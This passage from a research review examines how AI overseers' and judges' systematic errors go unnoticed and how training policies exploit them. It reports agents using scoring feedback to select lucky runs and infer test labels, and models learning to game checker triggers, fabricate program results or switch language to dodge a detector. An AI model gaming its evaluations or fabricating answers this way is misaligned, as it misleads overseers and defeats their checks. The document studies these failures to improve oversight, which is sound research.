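*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The student copies the teacher's error along the directions in the data that the student learns and strongly reduces it along the others. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies simple image-recognition networks and finds that, when data is plentiful, students correct the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the correction. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training on weak labels.

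*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews earlier theories, in which a student can outperform its teacher because it has more capacity or is more heavily regularized. Neither condition reliably prevents the errors that matter most here. Extra capacity can also help the student learn the teacher's habits, and regularization tends to remove complicated patterns before simple ones such as a preference for longer answers.

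*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers errors that arise when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. The analysis guarantees that the student relies on the feature no more harmfully than the teacher when both models' training data have the same mix of groups. But the student can still be just as bad as the teacher, and a developer who chooses which outputs to label may change the mix, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

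An overseer's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful she is as a teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the best choice among several weak supervisors depends on which of their errors the student inherits. A supervisor who makes many unpredictable errors could be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors all depend on the length of the answer.

### Recent experiments

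*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than students trained on correct ones, and proposes teaching a system when to trust its weak teacher. The paper also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the new data differs from the training data.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the most striking improvement. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Their best method recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which could propose methods, run experiments and submit predictions for scoring. After a combined 800 hours, the agents' best method recovered 97%.

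One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, does roughly what Christiano said was necessary. Before fine-tuning, it estimates how likely the weak model is to mislabel each kind of item and combines that estimate with the strong model's own judgment. The non-identifiability argument still applies, because the mistakes could not be identified from the labels alone. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the strong model's initial judgments lean towards the correct answers.

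That assumption did not hold well for a larger system. When Wen and colleagues tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training setup, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which was within noise. They found the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspected a better way of eliciting those preferences might help.

The 97% also depended on information from outside the weak labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see scores calculated from the correct labels. Some agents used the scores to select lucky training runs or work out the labels of individual test items. The best method also helped on mathematics and coding datasets that the agents had not used to develop it, so the scoring does not explain all of the improvement. A second method helped on mathematics but failed on coding.

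A model's initial judgments may also lean towards something other than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that draw out a model's own view of what is true, either without any labels or with labels for a much easier task. In one test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

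In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one, which combined many simple classifiers, gave verdicts that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they pointed out that it uses similar confidence losses. They also warned that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels for comparison.

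### Errors that the input predicts

In experiments, strong models have corrected their supervisors' errors mainly when the models had already learned the task well from other data and had trouble predicting those errors. Stopping training early helped because the models had not yet learned all of the errors. In each experiment, researchers had correct labels, so they could confirm that the model was correcting errors and not adding new ones.

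Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors trivial to predict by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

They expected human overseers to be closer to this extreme than small language models are. Human writing contains many human judgments, so a model trained on it may easily predict a rater's mistakes, whereas nothing in its earlier training required it to predict a small model's. Their main results may therefore overstate how much correction to expect when people oversee the model. A preference for long or confident answers is a particularly unfavourable case, because the model can detect length and tone directly from the text,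 while checking whether an answer is true can take knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks.

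## Why uniform errors are harder to notice

Someone may still catch the mistakes a model has learned from its overseer, but most routine checks on a judgment signal work by finding mismatched verdicts on the same item. A noisy overseer produces some mismatches even on the items that mislead her, while a perfectly consistent model of her produces none.

### The lost alarm

The overseer in the worked example is right on 90% of ordinary items and 40% of misleading ones, and 20 of every 100 items are misleading. Suppose she judges each item twice, and a specialist who is always right settles the items on which her verdicts conflict. She contradicts herself on 18% of ordinary items and 48% of misleading ones, so the specialist sees about 24 items, 10 of them misleading. The only errors left are on items she got wrong both times, on average 0.8 ordinary items and 7.2 misleading ones. The number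 of wrong verdicts falls from 20 to 8.

The model of her also starts with 20 wrong verdicts, but it gives the same verdicts when run twice, so none are flagged and all 20 errors remain. If the specialist instead checked 24 of the model's verdicts at random, about 15 errors would remain.

The overseer's conflicts are useful because she is sometimes right about misleading items. If she were right on only 10% of them, she would contradict herself equally often on both kinds of item, and her errors on misleading items would fall only from 18 to about 16. So a person with a strong and steady prejudice can pass this check almost as easily as a model.

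### What comparing two judgments can reveal

In the earlier notation, a score is the sum of true quality $q$, systematic error $b$ and noise $\varepsilon$. If one overseer scores the same output twice, the difference between her scores is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q + b + \varepsilon_1) - (q + b + \varepsilon_2) = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

When one source scores the same item twice, its systematic error cancels in the difference between the scores, so repeat judgments measure only noise. If the scores come from two sources with different systematic errors, $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference also contains $b_1 - b_2$. A comparison can therefore reveal only the part of the systematic error that the two sources do not share.

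Comparing two raters will reveal one's dislike of hedges only if the other doesn't share it. If the company's instructions ask for "clear and direct" answers, all the raters may mark hedges down, and their agreement will be high partly because of this mistake.

Developers can also train several reward models on the same labels, each starting from different random settings, and treat a wide spread in their scores as a warning. The spread tends to be wide on outputs unlike anything in the training data, because the models may extrapolate differently. But if the data contain many hedged answers with low ratings, every model learns to penalize hedging and the spread stays narrow.

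The most common test of an overseer model compares its scores with held-out labels from the same overseer. The score and the label both contain the error $b$, so it cancels again.

Held-out labels from a noisy overseer do contain evidence of the model's systematic error, though. In the worked example, the model matches 84 of 100 held-out verdicts. Of the 16 mismatches, 8 are the overseer's slips on ordinary items and 8 are the model's errors on misleading items. Someone who reviewed the mismatches with a specialist would find the systematic error in half of them. A developer who sees only the 84% figure will probably attribute the mismatches to the overseer's noise.

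### Consistent judges with and without bias

AI judges give some evidence on how closely repeatability is related to bias, although most are not models of a particular overseer. Norman and colleagues ran such judges several times on the same pairs of answers and also tested for *position bias*, a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. They measured bias as how far a judge's actual rate was from one half.

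On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, two judges had both a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, which means it chose one of the positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The paper counts 16 judges with both measurements, but its detailed results list 17.

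Most of the judges did not show this combination. Eight reached a reliability of 0.95, and the other six had biases between 0.004 and 0.057. Their average bias was 0.035, slightly below the 0.040 average for the nine less consistent judges. The study therefore shows that a judge can be both highly consistent and strongly biased, but not that one causes the other.

JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct, so its results show more clearly how little rerunning a judge reveals about its errors. The table lists the three judges whose verdicts changed least between runs.

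| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | Agreement with the correct labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |

A developer who only reran the judges would have considered these three equally good. Qwen 3 8B contradicted itself on more than a third of the pairs, but only when someone changed the order.

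### When different judges make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, so comparing their verdicts can miss some of the errors that reruns miss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Kohli (2026) found that nine frontier models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried only about two "effective votes" as judges. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators.

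The number of effective votes depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Suppose that $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $v$, and that any two of them correlate at $\phi$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{v}{k}\big[1 + (k-1)\phi\big]$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

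$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that number above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of these verdicts were wrong. Unanimous errors like these would have been extremely rare if the judges had erred independently. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong answer. Part of the problem was that the judges shared a tendency to see contradictions. "Contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong verdicts on the items that every judge got wrong, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

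Disagreement among the judges was still useful. The panel's majority verdict was wrong on 280 items, and at least one judge dissented on 251 of them. A developer who sent every split verdict to a person would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but the person would have had to review 681 items. Fewer items may need review elsewhere, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree.

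Judges can also err together because some items are hard. To control for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the 0.391, although what people find hard may differ from what language models find hard. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less. Their corresponding number of effective votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the study's three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges. This comparison somewhat favours people, because errors were measured against their own majority verdict.

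Other studies also found shared errors, to varying degrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. When judges compared two AI systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where a corrected analysis found no significant difference.

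Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts per item from each judge, with enough randomness for the verdicts to vary. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, the correlation between errors in a judge's repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. By Kohli's formula, five such votes are worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of items with one vote and 48.2% with five.

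Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some of this may be because one wrong option is closer to the truth than the others. But if the pattern holds for judges, a second model is less likely to expose the errors that remain in the best models.

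*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a "decision model" sold as a cheaper alternative, so using a different kind of judge did little to expose them. Judges of the two kinds also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper could not determine why. Possible reasons include shared training, unstated conventions in the labels, and disagreement among the human raters. If either of the last two is responsible, some of the apparent errors would be faults in the human labels.

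### When the human standard is unreliable

The quality of the human standard is a serious problem in Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues' *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges then compared its analyses with the court's reasoning and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

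The AI judges agreed with one another much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for several raters and ordered scales, was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the students. Yet each judge's ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average rating. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

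The low human agreement makes that conclusion uncertain. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

The square-root rule then limits the expected correlation with that average to $\sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.48$, so even a judge that perfectly predicted what law students think on average would look mediocre on this test. The best of the three AI judges, at 0.33, reached about two-thirds of that limit, and the worst, at 0.16, reached about a third. These figures are rough because alpha is not quite the same as reliability and 22 cases are few.

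The students may also have agreed more than alpha suggests. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all of the ratings were near the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce most of that agreement, and it raises alpha very little. The judges' ratings were more spread out, at least for the analyses that GPT-5.4 wrote without legal guidance. In those analyses, the judges marked 8% of the steps as missing and the students marked 4%. Agreement on even a few zeros among fours and fives raises alpha considerably.

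The contrast disappeared on another criterion, the conciseness of the analyses, where alpha was 0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students. Both groups also ranked the quality of GPT-5.4's three sets of instructions in the same order. The study is good evidence that judges can agree with one another without matching people closely, but weak evidence that the judges were wrong where they differed from the students.

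### Coefficients that describe the items

Some reliability statistics do not require a second judge or even a second run, which makes them attractive to developers. Zhu examined one of them, KR-20, with a judge that marked science answers against checklists of ten claims. KR-20 measures internal consistency across the lines of the checklist. With $K$ lines and $p_j$ for the share of answers that the judge marks as satisfying line $j$,

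$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{total score})}\right)$$

The formula describes variation among answers and among checklist lines. It has no term for the judge, because one judge using one prompt provides no variation between judges. A mistake the judge repeats throughout one answer therefore looks like a property of that answer, and a mistake it repeats on one line across many answers looks like a property of that line.

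Suppose the judge marks one line as satisfied in every answer, including those that don't mention the claim. Then $p_j$ is 1, so the line adds nothing to the sum, and every total rises by one point, which leaves the variance unchanged. The coefficient is almost the same as it would be without the line.

This is how the judge's verdicts could have nearly the same coefficient as error-free ones. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a 20% error rate had a slightly higher coefficient (0.457) than one with a 10% error rate (0.451), because the answers it marked differed more in quality. KR-20 can show whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently, but Zhu argues that answering any question about the judge itself requires either correct labels or variation in how the developer words the instructions.

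In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) add typing errors and line breaks to a judge's prompt and replace words with synonyms, then estimate how stable the judge's measurements are. They compare a judge with human ratings only if it passes this stage. They also treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this kind of reliability, too, depends on how much the rated samples differ.

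Choi and colleagues' figures support the objection. When seven judges rated the same set of dialogues, their reliability was between 0.34 and 0.53 for whether a dialogue was understandable, but between 0.79 and 0.86 for whether it was coherent. The low figures probably reflect the yes-or-no scale for understandability and a shortage of dialogues that failed it, since it is unlikely that all seven models could judge coherence but not whether a dialogue made sense. Rewording the prompt is a good way to find errors that depend on the wording, but it will miss a judge that penalizes hedges under every wording.

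### Why models are easier to test than people

There is also a strong argument that uniform errors can be easier to notice when an algorithm makes them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) observes that it is often extremely hard to establish whether a person has discriminated. A manager who turns down a female applicant can usually give another reason, and may believe it. Nobody can erase his memory of the interview and present the same applicant to him as a man. Investigators can rerun an algorithm on the same application with only the sex changed, and can examine the data behind it and what its developers trained it to predict. The paper stresses that these benefits depend on suitable legal requirements.

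The same argument applies to the rater who dislikes hedges. Suppose again that she deducts two points for a hedge and that her scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points. To measure the penalty, a company could have her score answers with and without the hedge. The difference between two such scores has a variance of $9 + 9 = 18$, so estimating the average penalty to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about $1.96^2 \times 18 \approx 69$ pairs, or 138 judgments. She might also notice what the company was testing and change her behaviour. A noise-free model of her would show the two-point penalty in a single pair, and the company could repeat the test on thousands of answers to see when the penalty grows or shrinks.

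Consistency is what makes this possible. Subtracting one judgment from another hides a systematic error when both judgments contain it. But if the company removes the feature that triggers the error from one of the two versions, without changing the quality of the answer, then

$$s(\text{with feature}) - s(\text{without feature}) = b + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

and the less noise there is, the more clearly $b$ stands out. Finding an edit that leaves quality unchanged can be difficult, since removing a hedge may make a wrong answer worse.

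Position bias is the easiest case, because the order of two answers can't affect which one is better. Suppose answer A deserves a lead of $d$ points over answer B, and a judge gives a bonus of $c$ to whichever comes first. A leads by $d + c$ when it comes first and by $d - c$ when it comes second. Half the difference between these leads is the bias, $c$, and their average is the correct lead, $d$. If the judge gives only verdicts, a developer can accept those that stay the same when the order is swapped and treat the rest as ties or pass them to a person. Swapping the order would have exposed Qwen 3 8B's bias on JudgeBench without any correct labels.

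This test is still necessary for stronger judges. MiniMax-M2.7 was the most accurate judge on one of the four datasets that Yang, Hou and Yang used, but it changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when they swapped the answers.

A preference for long answers is another well-known bias, and its measured size seems to depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang, Hou and Yang added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers and found a clear effect, measuring the bias at 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used mostly different judges and different questions. But the padding test changes only one feature at a time, while a correlation across ordinary answers mixes the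 effect of length with the effects of everything that goes along with it.

Uniform errors can also be easier to correct once someone has labels to compare them with. When Zhu checked the judge against correct verdicts, it had accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Of its 85 errors, 25 fell on five of the 130 checklist lines. A team could start by rewriting those five lines, whereas random errors would have given it no particular lines to rewrite.

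### Errors that nobody suspects

Uniform errors are therefore harder to notice in routine checks, which repeat a judgment without changing whatever triggers the error, but easier to notice in a test aimed at a particular feature. Developers routinely swap the order of answers because researchers have documented position bias for years. But nobody would have tested Kohli's panel for a habit of seeing contradictions without first suspecting it.

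An automated search could vary hundreds of features of the answers without anyone having to suspect a particular one first. It would show that the model of the rater gives hedged answers lower scores, but recognising this as a mistake still requires a standard that doesn't come from the rater's judgments.

A random sample of items with trusted labels can reveal an error that nobody suspected. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of such labels to identify mistakes that judges share. In the worked example, a specialist who checked 30 of the model's verdicts would find about six errors, all on items with the same misleading feature. The overseer would also make about six errors in 30 verdicts, but two or three would be slips on ordinary items, which would make the pattern harder to see. An error that affects a fifth of all items should therefore be found quickly if anyone checks.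 But if the feature occurred in only one item in a hundred, the specialist would have to check about 300 items to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The specialist must also not share the error in order to notice it. For a quality such as helpfulness, the trusted labels come from other people, often colleagues who wrote the rater's instructions. If they, like the rater, find a plain answer more helpful than a hedged one, they will approve the model's verdicts.

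## Why uniform errors are easier for a policy to exploit

A policy can exploit an error that specialists have not yet recognised and so cannot correct, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar search for high scores, in which a program repeatedly rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding code filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the program kept the rewrite. The resulting ratings were perfectly consistent but did not distinguish good software from bad.

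Random errors offer a policy less to profit from, because no kind of output reliably triggers them.

### How random errors slow learning

In many training setups, a checker pays the policy 1 point for each output it approves and nothing for the rest. The checker may be a program, a judge or an overseer model. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it approves, and its *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If its errors are purely random, every correct output earns the point with probability $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ and every wrong output earns it with probability $\mathrm{FPR}$. On average, a correct output therefore earns more than a wrong one by

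$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

If an overseer approves 70% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5. Correct outputs still earn more on average than wrong ones, but the gap is half what a perfect checker would give. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation, in which the expected reward is the correct reward multiplied by $J$, plus a constant. The constant cancels in the usual algorithms, which compare each output's reward with the average for several outputs to the same prompt.

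Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a policy over time. If $p$ is the share of its answers that are wrong, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathrm{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which the algorithm divides by. Everything after the minus sign except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone determines the direction. Wrong answers die out when $J$ is positive and take over when it is negative. When $J$ is zero, the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

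If the overseer who approves 70% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones errs purely at random, a model that returns her more likely verdict on each output makes no errors, which raises $J$ from 0.5 to 1.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Policies can learn even when many of the rewards are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped 50%, which makes $J$ zero, the policy failed to learn.

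These errors were perfectly uniform within each question, since every wrong answer to a flipped question earned the point and every right answer lost it. But deliberately answering wrongly would have earned the point on only 40% of the questions. To exploit a consistent error, a policy therefore also needs some way to produce the error where it earns points.

Other results in the review are less reassuring:

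- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.
- Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual outputs, instead of whole groups, cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
- In a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending partly on the model. Some of this loss may have come from other training settings.
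- In the Python experiment, accuracy with $J$ at 0.3 was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

The penalty can stop noisy training short of the result that clean training would reach. According to the earlier formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{J/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, a perfect checker takes the policy to 99.995% correct, while a checker with a $J$ of 0.2 takes it to only 88%, however long training runs.

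### When removing noise makes an exploit pay

Suppose a policy is working on a difficult task and 60% of its honest attempts succeed. The overseer reliably approves the successes and rejects the failures. The policy can also write in a misleading style that looks plausible but never accomplishes the task, and she approves any given output in this style 55% of the time. At one point per approval, honest work earns 0.60 points on average and the misleading style earns 0.55, so a policy trained on her own verdicts will learn to work honestly.

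A model that returns the overseer's more likely verdict still approves 60% of the honest attempts, because she wasn't hesitating over those. But it approves every output in the misleading style, which raises that style's average reward from 0.55 to 1.00. Honest work used to lead by 0.05 and now trails by 0.40.

Removing noise can also protect against an exploit. If the overseer approved the style only 45% of the time, the model would reject it every time. The four cases in the table assume that 5% of outputs use the style at the start and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training can change how often the policy uses the style but not how often honest attempts succeed.

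| Honest attempts that succeed | Style outputs the overseer approves | Final share of style when the overseer trains the policy | Final share of style when her model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 3% | 74% |
| 60% | 45% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 30% | 45% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 75% | 19% | 74% |

In the third row, honest work succeeds so rarely that the style earns more reward from the noisy overseer, and her model removes that incentive. In the last row, the overseer already favours the wrong output on average, so removing her noise strengthens an existing incentive to use the style. The same is true of the rater who picks a plain wrong answer over a hedged one eight times in ten. A chatbot trained directly on her choices would also learn to drop its hedges, but more slowly than one trained on her model.

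The first row also depends on how the model reports its verdicts. A well-calibrated model could give the misleading style 0.55 points, which would leave honest work ahead. And if the overseer had a 60% chance of approving each honest attempt, successful or not, the model would approve all of them and the two behaviours would receive the same reward.

$J$ changes as the policy learns, so it does not predict any of this. At the start, 43% of outputs are wrong and only 5% use the style, so the model's false-positive rate is $5/43$, or about 12%, and its $J$ is 0.88. Once 74% of outputs use the style, $J$ falls to about 0.12. The share of outputs the model approves rises from 62% to 90%, while the share that are correct falls from 57% to 15%. $J$ stays positive throughout, but the simple formula fails because wrong outputs no longer all have the same chance of approval.

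### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested how different errors in the checker affect training. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could check every answer. They chose the difficulty so that both models got about 20% right at the start and about 90% after training with a perfect checker. They then added one type of error at a time to the checker and trained each model for 500 steps.

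Some of the checker's errors were random, while others depended on the output: it rejected correct answers written in a certain format, accepted wrong answers that were close enough, or accepted anything containing a particular word. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
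| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm in most runs, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But a model can't always avoid such errors. If a checker rejected every answer on some subject, the model would get no useful signal about that subject.

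The systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every output then earned the point, so there were no score differences within a group for the algorithm to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a *plateau*.

Rewarding the word "Certainly" produced a plateau, while rewarding "python" produced a collapse, because the two words came with different behaviour. The model put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it used "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. It couldn't run the program, so rewarding the word also rewarded making up answers.

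To measure this difference, the researchers defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, meaning the feature that sets off the error. They took the outputs that contained the trigger $t$, a set $S_t$, and averaged how much better or worse than their group these outputs were:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have had with a perfect checker. $C(t)$ is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be correct more often than others. The researchers then trained one copy of OLMo3-7B for each of about 60 three-word triggers. These four show the range of results:

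| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat its instructions |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Correct working that includes the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct working without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Correct working that includes the phrase |

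The model would have been rewarded every time it used the phrase "Let me verify", but it stopped using it. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct answers seldom contained the phrase, so rewarding correct answers did not make it more common. Another trigger, "reason step by", had a similar conditional advantage but was more common at the start, and it ruined the model.

The number of errors at the start is a poor predictor of the outcome. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer errors at the start than a checker that accepted both, but it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker steadily pushed models towards overestimating or underestimating, while the two-sided checker did not.

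The main patterns recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But an instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. For the same model, accepting near misses often led to a collapse instead of a plateau.

### A trigger that pays only some of the time

The appendix to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* contains the closest test of whether consistency makes an error easier to exploit. The researchers used the same triggers but had the checker make the error only some of the time. When "python" triggered the error 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

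An overseer who approved "python" outputs 80% of the time would correspond to the run that recovered. A model that always returned her more likely verdict would approve them every time, as in the 100% run, where accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The models did not exploit the trigger at 50%, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to its conditional advantage being too low. But conditional advantage is calculated from a perfect checker's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the real checker makes the error. Using the 50% trigger also scored higher than honest work at the start, averaging at least 0.5 points when the models were getting only about 20% of the problems right.

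A more likely explanation is that Qwen soon got more reward from solving the problems honestly than from using an unreliable trigger. It can learn to get about 86% of these problems right, which is better than a trigger that works 50% or 80% of the time but worse than one that always works. This would also explain why Qwen first exploited the 80% trigger and then recovered. Egashira and colleagues did not test this explanation.

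An unreliable trigger also leaves some reward for answering correctly. Suppose that a wrong answer containing the trigger earns the point with probability $t$, while a correct answer always earns it. Among outputs that contain the trigger, $J$ is then $1-t$. A policy that already uses the trigger therefore gains half a point on average by also getting the answer right if $t$ is 0.5, but nothing if $t$ is 1. This fits the results for "Certainly" and for near misses, where training also improved as the error became less frequent.

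In the test, the researchers made the checker's errors both fewer and less consistent, whereas modelling a real overseer can reduce her errors on some outputs while increasing them on others. Their checker was otherwise always right, so there were no other errors for greater consistency to remove.

### Which errors a policy finds

A policy can't learn to exploit an error unless some of its outputs trigger the error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that researchers had altered to accept every answer written without a required box around it. In one setup, the policy began to exploit this after 150 training steps, when the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 outputs had an answer without the box, and the policy never exploited the error.

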